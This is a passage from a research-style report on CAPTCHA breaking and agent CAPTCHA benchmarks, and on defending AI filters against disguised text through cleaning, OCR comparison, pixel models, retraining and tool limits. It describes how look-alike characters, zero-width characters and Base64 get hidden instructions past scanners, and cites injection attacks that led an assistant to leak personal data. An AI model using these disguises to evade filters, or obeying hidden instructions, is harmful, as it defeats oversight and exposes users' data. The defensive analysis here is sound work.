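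The security of a CAPTCHA, like that of encryption, rests on the assumption that a particular problem is hard for computers. The designer picks a problem that AI researchers agree is hard and shows that any program that passes the test could be used to solve it. The test's code must be public, with only its random choices kept secret. Von Ahn and colleagues called this a win-win situation because either the test holds and websites can tell people from programs, or someone breaks it and AI has advanced.

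They also showed that repeating a test can widen a small gap. Suppose people pass one test with probability β and the best program passes with probability η. The website sets *m* fresh tests in a row and admits anyone who passes more than *k* of them. If β is larger than η, some choice of *m* and *k* will admit people with probability at least 1 − ε and the program with probability at most ε, however small ε is. The number of tests needed is at most of the order of

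ln(1/ε) / (β − η)²

For example, if people pass 90% of the time and a program passes a third of the time, requiring at least seven passes in ten tests would admit about 99% of people and 2% of programs. But few visitors would put up with ten tests. As the program's pass rate approaches that of people, β − η shrinks towards zero and the number of tests needed grows without limit. If the program's pass rate exceeds that of people, repeating the test keeps out people instead of programs.

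### Finding words in clutter

Mori and Malik, in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, broke two of the Carnegie Mellon tests in 2003. EZ-Gimpy, which Yahoo was using, showed one distorted word on a cluttered background. Their first program worked from letters to words:

1. It compared outlines in the image with the outlines of 26 clean letters and guessed where each letter might be.
2. It linked guesses that could stand next to each other in a word.
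3. It discarded every word in the test's 561-word dictionary that contained a three-letter sequence missing from those links.
4. It compared the few remaining words with the image in detail and chose the best match.

The program identified 158 of 191 words, or 83%. A second program, which looked for whole words from the start, identified 176, or 92%.

In the harder test, Gimpy, words were laid over one another in pairs, and users had to name any three. Mori and Malik found that letters cut out of these images were almost impossible to read, although the words were clear when seen whole. The whole-word program named three correct words in 8 of 24 images. This success rate made the test useless, because a program can request thousands of tests and get through many times even if it fails most of them.

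Mori and Malik used methods developed for recognizing objects in general, so their success reflected some progress in AI. The small dictionary also helped a great deal, because a program choosing among 561 known words doesn't need to read as well as one that might be shown any string of letters.

### Single letters and the spaces between them

Reading a distorted string involves two jobs. Segmentation means finding where each letter is, and recognition means deciding which letter it is. In 2004 Chellapilla and Simard, in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, reported that most commercial tests were hard only at the recognition stage and that machine learning could easily break them. (HIP was another name for a CAPTCHA.)

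*Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) then compared a neural network with 44 employees of a large software company. Both saw one character at a time, so neither had to segment the text. Two experiments used bent characters, and five used characters covered or broken by lines. For each experiment, the network trained on 90,000 characters with the same kinds of distortion.

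The network did as well as people or better in all seven experiments. The difference was largest where the distortion was severe. When small ripples ran through the letters, people did well up to a strength of 40 but poorly at 60. The network still scored above 99.5% at 60 and above 96% at 80. Thick lines drawn across the letters were hardest for both, because they covered too much of each letter.

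The network had practiced on 90,000 letters. This was fair in a test of security, since an attacker can practice too, but it means the result doesn't show that the network was a better reader in general. Chellapilla and Simard had needed a separate recognizer for each website's style.

Once recognizing letters no longer separated people from programs, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005), in *Building segmentation based human friendly human interaction proofs*, proposed making segmentation the hard part. Designers could push letters together and join them with stray lines, so that a program couldn't tell where one letter ended. This also made the text harder for people to read, because of crowding. A footnote to the 2005 experiments contained a warning that a solver doesn't have to segment and recognize letters separately, and that people very likely do both at once.

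Microsoft used a CAPTCHA designed to resist segmentation and intended to limit programs to one success in 10,000 attempts. In 2008 Jeff Yan and Ahmad Salah El Ahmad, at Newcastle University, used simple image processing to segment more than 90% of its images correctly, taking about a twelfth of a second for each. They estimated that a complete attack would succeed more than 60% of the time. This break fits the win-win argument badly, because the test had a shortcut that made it possible to break without solving the hard problem behind it.

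### Reading the whole string at once

In 2013 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google built a neural network to read house numbers in Street View photographs. It took in the whole image and produced the digits in order, without a separate segmentation step. The same design read the hardest distorted text from reCAPTCHA, Google's own CAPTCHA service, with 99.8% accuracy. Late in 2014 Google began to let many visitors through with a click on a checkbox instead of a test of distorted text.

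This was the kind of break hoped for in the 2003 theory, because the network was useful for making maps. The network had learned from millions of examples, but in 2017 the AI company Vicarious published a model that needed far fewer and solved two thirds of reCAPTCHA's text puzzles. Vicarious also tested an ordinary deep network that had scored about 90% on such puzzles. When the space between letters grew by 15%, a change that people barely notice, the network's score fell to 38%. So a machine could beat people at one style of distorted text and still fail on a slightly different one.

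### Traffic lights and tired humans

Picture grids replaced distorted words, and visitors had to pick out every square that contained, say, a traffic light. By 2016 researchers could solve about 70% of reCAPTCHA's image puzzles, partly because the service reused pictures. In 2024 Andreas Plesner, Tobias Vontobel and Roger Wattenhofer, at ETH Zurich, trained an existing object detector on such pictures and used it to solve all of the puzzles. They also found that, besides the puzzles, the service relied heavily on visitors' cookies and browsing history.

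Meanwhile the tests had become hard for people. In 2023 Andrew Searles and colleagues had about 1,400 people solve the kinds of CAPTCHA then used on popular websites, and compared their results with those of published attacks. According to 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), a Chinese news article, people were right 50 to 85% of the time and programs 85 to 100%. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and programs less than one.

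The programs' scores came from earlier papers, often on older versions of a test, so the comparison was indirect. For distorted text, though, the difference is too large for that to matter much. A website that required several such strings in a row would mostly screen out people.

### How agents do on current puzzles

An agent that browses the web has to operate a puzzle as well as understand it, and several benchmarks test both abilities. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) gave agents 20 types of puzzle, such as counting dice or rotating objects. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adopted those types and added 50,000 new examples, most of them for training. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types, including old-fashioned distorted text. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced 27 new types designed to stop agents.

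| Benchmark | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| *Open CaptchaWorld*, May 2025 | 93.3% | 40% (OpenAI's o3) |
| Song and colleagues, June 2026 | not tested | 90.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Zhang and colleagues, September 2026 | 94.1% | 71.7% (a small model trained on the puzzles) |
| Liu and colleagues, February 2026 | 98.8% | 5.9% (GPT-5.2) |

Distorted text is no longer an obstacle for AI models. Four of the models that Song and colleagues tested, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, read all of it. They did much worse at clicking icons in the right order, which even Claude Opus 4.6 managed only 55.5% of the time.

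Many CAPTCHA failures have little to do with reading. Before training, the small model in *CaptchaArena* solved 11.4% of the puzzles. It averaged 56.6% on the four types that submit automatically, but at most 0.5% on each of the sixteen types that require pressing a submit button, usually because it never pressed the button. After training on 12,000 puzzles, it submitted 96.8% of the time and solved 70.5%. Further training by trial and error added 1.2 percentage points. Three commercial models solved between 49.4% and 69.2% without special training.

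In principle, a website could still use the difference between people's 94.1% success rate and agents' 71.7%. If each attempt were independent, a test of twenty puzzles that allowed three mistakes would admit 97% of people, but also 14% of agents. Using only the puzzle types that agents fail most often would work better, because four of the twenty types accounted for about three fifths of the gap between the small model and people.

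Individual cases from September 2026 include both success and failure. GPT-6 completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a comic web game whose tasks include finding Waldo, drawing a perfect circle and parking a car. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, passed on an account of a powerful Claude model that couldn't decide which of several shapes was the odd one out and kept reconsidering the same pictures until the test expired. One failure is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a time limit can stop an agent that might eventually have found the answer.

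### Puzzles chosen because machines fail them

The 5.9% result in Liu and colleagues' benchmark looks like a return to the old gap between people and machines. To solve the puzzles, visitors must judge shadows and reflections, follow objects over time, mentally fold boxes or read text made of moving dots. People took 31 seconds on average, while agents with high reasoning settings took 16 to 77 minutes on some puzzles. Testing GPT-5.2 cost over $3,000. More reasoning hardly helped. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 0.6% at its lowest reasoning setting to 3.2% at its highest.

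Part of this result comes from how the researchers chose the puzzles. They kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a pilot set and people solved over 90% of a small sample. The benchmark therefore shows that designers can still find tasks that current agents fail, but not how long agents will keep failing them. In some failures, the agent looked at the right part of a jigsaw but pressed submit without dragging any pieces. Training largely removed this sort of mistake from the *CaptchaArena* model.

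Older puzzles give some idea of how long a new one is likely to last. Liu and colleagues found that newer models solved 80 to 100% of the puzzles of two types that *Open CaptchaWorld* had used less than a year before. An earlier design hid words that became visible only as they moved. Its makers believed it was secure, but researchers recovered the words with up to 89.2% accuracy by combining the frames.

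CAPTCHAs can also exploit weaknesses that only machines have. *A blessing in disguise* (2019) proposed adding small changes to pictures that confuse recognition programs but hardly bother people. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) tests a solver that can recover from such changes. According to Schneier's *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (2026), the solver combines a fast detector with a slower general model and solves 85.4% of puzzles across 16 classes. Changes aimed at the detector could cut its accuracy to zero, but they didn't affect the general model, and the solver retrained the detector on that model's answers. In a simulated year of monthly attacks, the detector recovered every time.

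### Judging the visitor instead of the answer

Websites have been using fewer puzzles, partly because puzzles drive customers away. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 shows the visitor nothing. It uses signals from the browser and the visitor's behavior to score each visit between 0 and 1, and the website decides what to do with low scores. Cloudflare's Turnstile checks the browser in the background. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) examined the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites and found that 35,786 of them used one of four major CAPTCHA services. Two thirds of these used reCAPTCHA v3. The real number of protected sites is higher, since many put their tests on sign-up or checkout pages.

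Song and colleagues tried a simple version of the idea on eight types of puzzle, accepting a right answer only if the clicks and drags leading to it also looked plausible. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88.0% to 23.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 71.3% to 45.0%, which was now the highest score. The researchers wrote the plausibility rules themselves, so a commercial service might be easier or harder to satisfy.

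Behavioral signals also help against services that solve puzzles for attackers, a problem that no puzzle can fix. These services use people or programs and charge between ten cents and five dollars per thousand puzzles. A right answer therefore doesn't show that the visitor solved the puzzle. Ousat and colleagues tested seven such services, which succeeded every time against puzzles but only 23% of the time, on average, against reCAPTCHA v3.

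Browser agents had a different weakness, in that their success depended largely on the browser and account they used. Agents that a defense had rejected could pass in a browser that the defense trusted. Ousat and colleagues think this problem is inherent, because ordinary people must be able to produce the signals that earn this trust without effort, so attackers can acquire them too.

The signals also cause problems for honest visitors. Someone who blocks cookies or uses an unusual browser gives the service less information and may look suspicious. In 2026 Google announced new versions of reCAPTCHA that ask people to scan a code with a phone, but Android phones without Google's own software can't complete the check.

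### People the tests shut out

Visual CAPTCHAs are hardest for people with poor sight. Blind visitors rely on screen readers, which are programs, and the test is designed to stop programs from reading it. A text description of the picture would give the answer to screen readers, but also to every other program. Von Ahn and colleagues recognized in 2003 that success could depend on a person's language or senses, and gave color-blind visitors as an example.

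Many services offer a spoken test instead. This helps blind people who can hear well, but it also gives attackers a choice of tests, so the website is only as secure as the easier one. Researchers have passed audio tests with ordinary speech recognition. Checks that run in the background can spare a blind visitor the puzzle, but the service may still show one if it finds the visit suspicious.

Average pass rates hide this problem. A test that 95% of visitors pass may be passable for nearly all sighted people but impossible for blind people, who would still fail if they repeated it.

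### Phishing pages with a CAPTCHA at the door

Criminals now use CAPTCHAs to keep security programs out. Email services often use a program to open a message's links and attachments before the recipient does. If a link leads to a CAPTCHA, the program may reach only what looks like a routine security check. The recipient solves it and reaches a fake sign-in page that steals their password.

Microsoft counted 11.9 million phishing attacks of this kind in March 2026, more than twice as many as in February and the highest monthly figure in a year. In one campaign, criminals sent over 1.2 million messages to more than 53,000 organizations between 23 and 25 February. The messages were about pensions, unpaid invoices and voicemail. Each had an attached image file that opened a CAPTCHA in the browser and then the fake sign-in page.

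Attackers here use a reading gap to bypass a scanner. The scanner approves the CAPTCHA page but can't reach the harmful page behind it, which it would have blocked. Microsoft counted only the attacks it detected, so its count can't show how often the method gets past a scanner. A scanner that solved the CAPTCHA could inspect the page behind it, so better CAPTCHA solvers would help defenders here.

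Some criminals put up fake CAPTCHAs that tell visitors to prove they are human by copying a command and running it. The command installs malicious software. This works because people have learned from years of real tests to follow odd instructions without asking why.

### What carries over to AI safeguards

CAPTCHAs depend on a gap between human and machine reading, so progress in machine reading ruined distorted text as a test. The same progress should help filters read disguised text, because a filter needs to be able to read whatever the other readers can. The record is encouraging, since researchers could usually train a machine to read a style of distorted text when they had enough examples of it.

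Breaking a CAPTCHA is much easier than closing a gap between human and machine reading, however. In both contests the attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only occasionally. Poor reading is therefore enough to break a CAPTCHA, and Mori and Malik defeated Gimpy by reading one image in three. A filter does the reading for the defender, so it has to be right almost every time. At Mori and Malik's rate, it would miss two disguised messages in three. The best agent's 90% on Song and colleagues' puzzles would be more than enough to defeat a CAPTCHA, but it would be a weak score for a filter.

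The order of moves is also reversed. A CAPTCHA designer invents a disguise, and attackers then need time to learn it. Von Ahn and colleagues counted this as an advantage, because a solver written next year can't undo a decision that a website made today. With a filter, the attacker invents the disguise and gets the same advantage, since retraining the filter later won't recall a message it has already let through. People attacking a public CAPTCHA could also train on unlimited samples of it, but a filter's developers can't do that with a trick they haven't seen yet.

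CAPTCHAs also tested only one kind of gap, in which people can read something that machines can't. Their history has little relevance to white text or altered fonts that fool a human reviewer, because better machine vision doesn't change what the reviewer can see.

The move to signals about the visitor applies partly to AI safeguards. Such signals caught most of the loan emails with invisible characters, regardless of their wording. They are less useful when an established customer asks a model for something harmful, or when a trusted colleague forwards a document with hidden text, because the account looks normal and the filter still has to read the text.

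Defenders could borrow two methods from the attackers. The first is to copy the solver that retrains itself. A small filter could read everything, and a larger model could label the inputs the filter can't classify reliably, so that the filter can be retrained on them. In the 2026 simulation, labels that were right only about 70% of the time worked as well as perfect ones. The second is to pay human moderators to read text that the filter can't, just as attackers pay people to solve puzzles, although this adds delay and exposes private messages to a stranger.

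## How well do cleaning, rendering and retraining work as defences?

Cleaning text before a model reads it removes invisible characters and replaces most known look-alike characters in English, with almost no overhead. Rendering the text as an image and reading that instead handles more kinds of change, but it is slower and adds errors. Retraining a model on damaged text helps mainly with damage that resembles the training examples. None of these defences stops an assistant from acting on a false sentence that it has read correctly, so operators also need to limit what the assistant can do.

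### Repairing the characters

A cleaner is a short program that rewrites text before it reaches the tokenizer, and each kind of change needs its own repair. For most uses, the cleaner can delete invisible characters, but direction controls need more care. In the payment example from *Bad Characters*, the screen shows account 1234, but the file stores 4321 and a direction control. Deleting the control would leave 4321, so the cleaner has to apply Unicode's layout rules and save the digits in the order a person sees. Alternatively, *Bad Characters* suggests dropping the controls when the text is displayed, so that the person sees 4321 too. The cleaner can carry out backspaces or warn the user about them, because ordinary messages hardly ever contain them.

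Unicode's normalisation forms standardise characters that have more than one encoding. *Data interference* (2025), a study of emojis and look-alikes in text collections, describes two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence covers different encodings of the same character, such as é stored as one code point or as e followed by an accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser and also matches circled and full-width letters with plain ones. The NFKC form merges characters that are equivalent in either way, which can change the meaning of a text, for example by turning 10² into 102.

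Look-alikes from other scripts need a separate mapping table, which the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also called Unicode Technical Standard 39, provides. The next table shows what happens to four words when a cleaner applies NFKC and then replaces Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters.

| Stored text | After NFKC | After the look-alike table |
|---|---|---|
| ｇａｒｄｅｎ, in full-width letters | garden | garden |
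| gаrden, with a Cyrillic а | no change | garden |
| сад, Russian for "garden" | no change | caд, with two Latin letters |
| сор, Russian for "litter" | no change | cop, all in Latin letters |

The look-alike table repairs the second word but damages the genuine Russian, so a filter that searches Russian messages for *сад* would no longer find it. The cleaner can avoid this by replacing letters only in words that mix scripts, but then it misses words spelled entirely with look-alikes, such as the standard's example *ѕсоре*, which looks like the English word *scope* but is all Cyrillic.

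The Consortium designed the table for comparing strings, not for rewriting them. To compare two strings, a program splits accented letters into letter and accent, deletes characters that are normally invisible, replaces each remaining character with a standard representative of its look-alikes, and splits any accented letters again. (The full version first puts the characters into display order.) The result is called a skeleton, and two strings with the same skeleton are confusable. Replacing text with its skeleton would ruin an account number containing a 1, for example, because the digit becomes a lowercase L.

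The order of the steps also matters, because the look-alike table and NFKC sometimes give different answers, as the developer paultendo points out in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. One example, from paultendo's *confusable detection without nfkc*, is ſ, the long s of old books. NFKC turns it into s because it is an old form of that letter, while the look-alike table turns it into f because it looks like one. The old spelling *ſun* can therefore become *sun* or *fun*, depending on which step runs first.

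### How well cleaning works

In October 2026, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* compared two defences against the look-alike characters that had got 41% of machine-written texts past a detector. Unicode normalisation (NFKC) made no difference. A table that mapped common look-alikes to Latin letters cut the figure to 2%. The test covered only one detector. It also used only English text, so it couldn't show any damage the table might do to Russian.

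A larger test from the same month covered nine detectors of machine-written text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) inserted zero-width characters into documents and then cleaned them. Cleaning restored 97% of the documents exactly, and every detector returned to its usual accuracy. With look-alike characters, cleaning brought detection back to between 86% and 104% of its usual rate.

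Shill and Nandi used a table of only 47 look-alikes. They also tried Unicode's full list, in which 1,861 entries lead to ordinary keyboard characters:

| | 47 look-alikes | Full Unicode list |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted characters removed | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered documents changed | 3% | 15% |
| Detection after cleaning, compared with usual | 86–104% | 80–105% |
| Detectors that wrongly flagged more human writing | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

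The full list removed far more look-alikes but worked no better, partly because it maps many characters to the same letter. A look-alike of capital I, for instance, becomes a small l. Shill and Nandi had chosen the short table to match the look-alikes in their test, an advantage most operators lack. Even so, it was missing a Cyrillic letter that resembles I, so cleaning restored only 31% of those documents exactly.

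Attackers can also hide text in a code such as Base64, which stores data as ordinary letters and digits. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tested a scanner for AI agents that make payments. The scanner caught instructions containing look-alikes, zero-width characters or full-width letters, but missed instructions in Base64. To catch those, it would have to decode the text and scan the result and, in case one code contains another, repeat both steps until decoding no longer changed the text.

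As with rewritten requests, the target model has to receive the cleaned copy, not the original.

### What cleaning can break

Some invisible characters are part of correct spelling. The Unicode Consortium gives a Persian example in which a string of letters means "names of", but means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner in the middle. The Malayalam word for *eyewitness* is misspelled without its non-joiner, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs a joiner to look right. Many emojis also need joiners. The emoji for a woman at a computer is made of a woman, a joiner and a laptop, and without the joiner it appears as two pictures.

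A more careful cleaner keeps these characters only where they can change how the text looks. The standard gives rules for doing this in names and identifiers. They allow a non-joiner between two Persian letters that would otherwise connect, but not in the middle of *garden*, because printed Latin letters don't connect. But in Tamil, most of the sequences the rules allow look the same with or without the joiner.

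Accents cause a similar problem. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) built a cleaner that removes all accents from text before a detector judges whether a machine wrote it. This does little harm in English, the only language they tested, but in German it would turn *schön* ("beautiful") into *schon* ("already").

Cleaning can also destroy evidence of who wrote a text, such as the invisible codes that teachers plant in homework. Dilworth (2026), in *Occluded Oculus*, studied how odd characters can instead hide a writer's identity from programs that compare writing styles. The most effective of the four methods tested was inserting invisible characters, look-alikes and variant spellings. Dilworth accepts that simple cleaning could defeat the odd characters, but notes that services with users in many languages have to let some of them through. Cleaning would reveal the writer's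 style to an investigator but erase the signs of disguise, so it helps to save the original alongside the cleaned copy.

### Reading a picture of the text

Rendering draws the text as an image and gives the model what OCR reads from it, so it needs no list of suspicious characters. In the OCR test described earlier, Boucher and colleagues used 500 altered sentences from each of their four families. After OCR, only some of the look-alikes still misled the translation model.

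Cleaning probably explains part of this result, since the program had applied the control characters before drawing the text. The researchers had also trained the OCR program on the one font they used. Even so, it sometimes misread unaltered sentences, which lowered the model's translation score on ordinary text by 6.2%. The researchers expected better OCR to reduce this loss.

The experiment drew sentences rather than whole pages, and the difference matters for documents. If a program extracts the characters from a page and redraws them in a standard font, white text turns black and the OCR program reads it. If the page's own font displays a stored *tea* as *eat*, the standard font displays *tea*. To recover what a person sees, the program has to render the original page with its own fonts, colors and layout. Text extraction avoids this computationally demanding step.

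Defences that read text from pictures can still be attacked with visible accents, because these change the picture. Unicode includes accents that attach to any letter before them. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) added up to five of these to a sentence and scored the translations by their overlap with a human version. With five accents, the score of a translation model protected by OCR fell from 60.9 to 24.2, and that of a model that translates directly from pictures fell from 57.9 to 24.5.

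The accents also misled an abusive-comment detector protected by OCR, although most people in a survey of 200 judged the sample sentences correctly. A human reviewer would notice the accents but not a zero-width space. A cleaner could remove accents that don't appear in ordinary words, but which accents those are depends on the language of the text.

Someone who controls the image itself has even more freedom. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) showed that tiny changes to an image of a document could alter the words OCR returned, and so change the output of a program that used those words. Pasting in altered letters one at a time didn't work against the best OCR of the time, which read whole strings instead of separate characters.

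### Comparing the picture with the extracted text

An operator can also have a program extract a page's text, run OCR on an image of the rendered page, and compare the two results place by place. White text on a white background appears only in the extracted version, and words inside a photograph appear only in the OCR version. An altered font produces different words in the same place. This comparison should catch many of the mismatches in Liu and Ming's PDF study, but published tests of the whole method are hard to find.

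False alarms are likely to be the main problem. An OCR program that reads 99.5% of characters correctly would produce about 15 differences on a 3,000-character page that nobody had tampered with. In the contract that named Maryland on the page and Delaware in the file, the only difference that mattered was one eight-letter word. Counting differences can't separate OCR errors from tampering, so the check has to give more weight to differences in names, numbers and words such as *not*.

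Legitimate documents have other differences between the text people see and the text machines read. Most of the presentations in Li's collection had speaker notes, which don't appear on the slides. A word split by a hyphen at the end of a line may be whole in the file, and an extractor may read two columns in the wrong order.

Encodings can also cause false differences. *Stringalign* (2026), which describes a tool for checking transcriptions, gives the example of Å, which can be encoded as one code point or as an A followed by a combining ring. Normalising both texts removes that difference, but not differences between look-alike characters. *Stringalign* lets users decide how to treat those, since the right choice depends on the purpose. An archive checking scanned letters might ignore a Cyrillic а in an English word, but a security check should report it.

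The choice of OCR program matters as well, because some programs rely heavily on context. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads pages of text from compressed pictures. When they disrupted the meaning of the text so that context couldn't help, the model's accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%. Older systems that find and read text in separate steps were much less affected.

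A program that fills in what a sentence probably says is unreliable for reading what is on the page, because it could replace an unexpected word with a likely one and hide the difference that the comparison should reveal.

### Models that take pixels instead of tokens

*Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust, Lotz and colleagues, 2022) introduced PIXEL, a model with no tokenizer. It draws text as a strip 16 pixels high and cuts the strip into up to 529 small squares. During training, a quarter of the squares are hidden and the model learns to redraw them. For such a model, a Cyrillic а is nearly the same input as a Latin a, and an invisible character has no effect.

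Rust and colleagues trained PIXEL on the same English text as BERT, a model that uses tokens. BERT was slightly better at labeling parts of speech in English (97.2% correct against 96.7%). In Coptic, PIXEL got 96.0% correct, while BERT got 26.5% because it read 93.6% of the text as "unknown" tokens. PIXEL also handled altered spelling better.

PIXEL wasn't built to write text. *MIXAR* (Hu, Tai and colleagues, April 2026) describes a model, trained on eight languages, that draws its answers one square at a time. Its answers were blurry at first because, when several letters could plausibly come next, the best guess for each separate pixel was an average of all of them. Further training that rewarded readable and correct squares improved the results.

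MIXAR also withstood altered spelling better than comparable models with tokenizers. Its largest version has only about half a billion parameters, so this result is weak evidence of how a much larger pixel model would compare with today's leading systems, which already recover many damaged words.

MIXAR comes with its own fonts. Ordinary drawing software uses whatever fonts a computer has and may silently substitute one for another, so the same text can produce different pixels on different machines. Using fixed fonts prevents this, but it also means MIXAR ignores a document's own font, so an altered font would mislead MIXAR too.

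Recent interest in having models read text as pictures comes mainly from the amount of computation long documents require. Optical compression represents a passage as a picture, which can take fewer tokens than the text. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) reported recovering more than ten text tokens from each image token. *Glyph* (2025) shortened inputs to between a third and a quarter of their length while performing about as well as text models of similar size, but its results depended on how it rendered the text. According to *RAGOCR* (2026), a newer version of DeepSeek-OCR better follows the reading order of complicated layouts.

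If such systems become common, more models will receive input closer to what people see. But heavy compression forces a model to guess more of the text, which makes it a poor choice for a filter, because the unexpected word may be the important one. Liang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-OCR failed completely at around 10,000 text tokens.

A pixel model is also vulnerable to general image problems, such as misleading accents and text that changes when a program shrinks the image. If only the filter reads pixels and the target model still reads tokens, the two can interpret the same message differently.

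### Training on damaged text

Retraining adds damaged copies of texts to the training data, each with the same label as its original, so that the model learns to ignore the damage. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) tried this and two other defences against look-alike characters: rules that restore the usual letters, and a way of representing letters by their appearance.

Mady and colleagues measured the effects of retraining and cleaning separately. They trained detectors of machine-written text on data that included twelve versions of each article, some with look-alike characters, zero-width spaces or other changes. For some detectors, they first cleaned the training data. The table shows how much machine-written text the detectors caught when they wrongly flagged 1% of human writing.

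| Training text | Text checked later | All test texts | With look-alikes | With zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Not cleaned | 79.5% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Not cleaned | Not cleaned | 93.8% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Not cleaned | Cleaned | 96.6% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The detector in the first row was never trained on these changes, because cleaning had turned the damaged training copies back into their originals and the software had then deleted them as duplicates. The deletions removed more than a third of the texts in one sample. The detector worked well on normal text but was almost useless on text with zero-width spaces. Training on the damaged copies solved most of the problem, and cleaning the texts before checking them solved the rest.

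Cleaning alone was nearly enough. A detector trained and run on cleaned text caught 94.5% overall, slightly more than the one that relied on retraining alone. That difference is too small to mean much, since three training runs of one version differed by more than ten percentage points. The differences in the last two columns are far larger.

More training on the same kinds of damage had little benefit. Mady and colleagues trained on about six times as many damaged texts by using the whole training set of their main benchmark. Detection rose by half a percentage point on that benchmark but fell by 3.4 points on another collection. The benefits also varied between models. RoBERTa beat BERT by nine points on the researchers' own validation data but scored nineteen points lower than BERT on the benchmark's hidden test.

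*Baszta* (2026), a safety classifier for Polish, also combined both methods. Its training data included look-alike characters, digits in place of letters and missing accents. Six kinds of damage still changed 8.7% of its verdicts, and cleaning reduced this to 3.0%. Despite the training, look-alikes alone changed 5.5% of verdicts before cleaning, though none afterward. Cleaning didn't try to restore missing accents, because it isn't always possible to tell which ones the writer left out.

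The test's makers call it a partly closed loop, because they created the damage themselves and knew how to reverse it. The same problem limits most evidence for retraining. The translation systems of 2017, for example, usually failed on damage they hadn't trained on. An attacker who knows what a filter trained on can look for a kind of damage it hasn't seen. Cleaning has the same weakness when it relies on a fixed list, but adding a character to a list takes minutes, while retraining a model takes new examples and another round of tests.

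### Odd encoding as a warning sign

A filter can also treat odd characters as a reason to look more closely, rather than only repairing them. For example, it can check whether a word mixes scripts. The Unicode standard lists the scripts that use each character, and treats digits and most punctuation as belonging to all scripts. A string is mixed if its characters have no script in common. The word *gаrden*, written with a Latin g and a Cyrillic а, fails this check. The standard makes exceptions for writing systems such as Japanese, which normally combines several scripts.

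This check misses *ѕсоре*, which uses only Cyrillic letters. A filter could instead flag every word that has a look-alike in another script, but that would include many ordinary Latin and Cyrillic words. Context helps narrow down which words to flag. In the standard's example, the word *circle* spelled with Cyrillic look-alikes deserves a warning in an address ending in *.com*, where the Latin spelling is normal.

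A filter can also compare the text before and after cleaning. Shill and Nandi describe an earlier detector, by Sai Teja and colleagues, that uses this difference as one of the inputs to a classifier. The comparison takes little computation but can easily produce too many false alarms. Cleaning with the short table of 47 look-alikes changed 3% of unaltered documents. If one document in 10,000 contained an attack and the filter flagged every document that cleaning changed, it would flag about 300 harmless documents for each attack with the short table, and about 1,500 with the full Unicode list.

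The warning works better for characters with few honest uses. Microsoft's rule for tag characters, for example, needed exceptions for only three flags.

Odd characters don't show what the writer intended, because grammar checkers and formatting tools can insert invisible characters into honest writing. When Shill and Nandi added zero-width characters to human documents, one detector that normally flagged 1% of human writing as machine-written flagged 98% of the altered documents. A detector that is more accurate on normal text could make this error more often. One method flagged 2% of the altered documents when it used a smaller language model and 99.9% when it used a larger, more accurate one.

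Cleaning oddly encoded text and reading it again, perhaps with a stronger model, is safer than rejecting it. Scanners that look for suspicious wording also raise false alarms. The payment scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* flagged harmless Hebrew policy text, code that contained words about payment, and tutorials with numbered steps. The paper proposed, among other remedies, separate settings for each language and a list of trusted websites for programmers.

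### Limiting what an assistant can do

All of these defenses are meant to make the machine read correctly. An operator can also assume that it will sometimes misread, or follow text it should ignore, and limit the damage. For example, once an assistant has read a web page or an email from a stranger, the software around it can withdraw its tools for sending messages, spending money or opening private files. Ordinary code has to enforce this rule, because hidden text could cause a model to ignore an instruction to follow it.

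Such limits could have stopped some of the attacks described earlier. Without its email tool, Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't have sent personal data to an outsider, even if it followed the disguised text. Trail of Bits' demonstration with calendar data also depended on an assistant that could use its tools without asking.

However, many useful tasks require both reading and acting. An assistant that pays invoices has to read documents from outsiders and then send money. One solution is to split the work between two models. The first has no tools. It reads the invoice and returns only a few fixed fields, such as the amount, the date and the account number. The second can make payments, but it receives only the fields and not the invoice. A hidden instruction to forward the user's email doesn't reach the second model because it fits none of the fields. A false account number can still get through,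 so the system has to compare it with the supplier's earlier invoices.

Asking the user to approve each payment helps only if the request shows what will happen. Ordinary code should build the request from the payment order and remove text-direction control characters from any text it displays. If the assistant writes the request instead, the hidden text that misled the assistant may also influence its description. People who get frequent requests also learn to approve them without reading, so it makes sense to ask only about actions that are hard to undo.

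A digital signature can prove that nobody changed a payment order after the user or agent signed it, but not that the agent chose the right account. If hidden text led the agent to choose the wrong account, the signature is still valid and the money goes there.

Limits on tools don't protect a user who relies on the assistant's answer. The assistants that repeated Li's false claim about a security certificate needed no special permissions. If the user then buys the product because of that claim, the user, not the assistant, takes the harmful action.

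## Is there a limit in principle to closing the gap?

A format could in theory give every reader, human or machine, the same characters, but it would have to give up much of its support for different languages and layouts. Limits appear when a format is rich enough to carry programs, when a filter has to judge what a text means or does, and when the filter has much less computing time than the model. Computer scientists have proved results about all three, but real systems only partly meet the assumptions. Differences in perception have been studied through experiments rather than proofs, and the results conflict on whether machines are becoming more like people.

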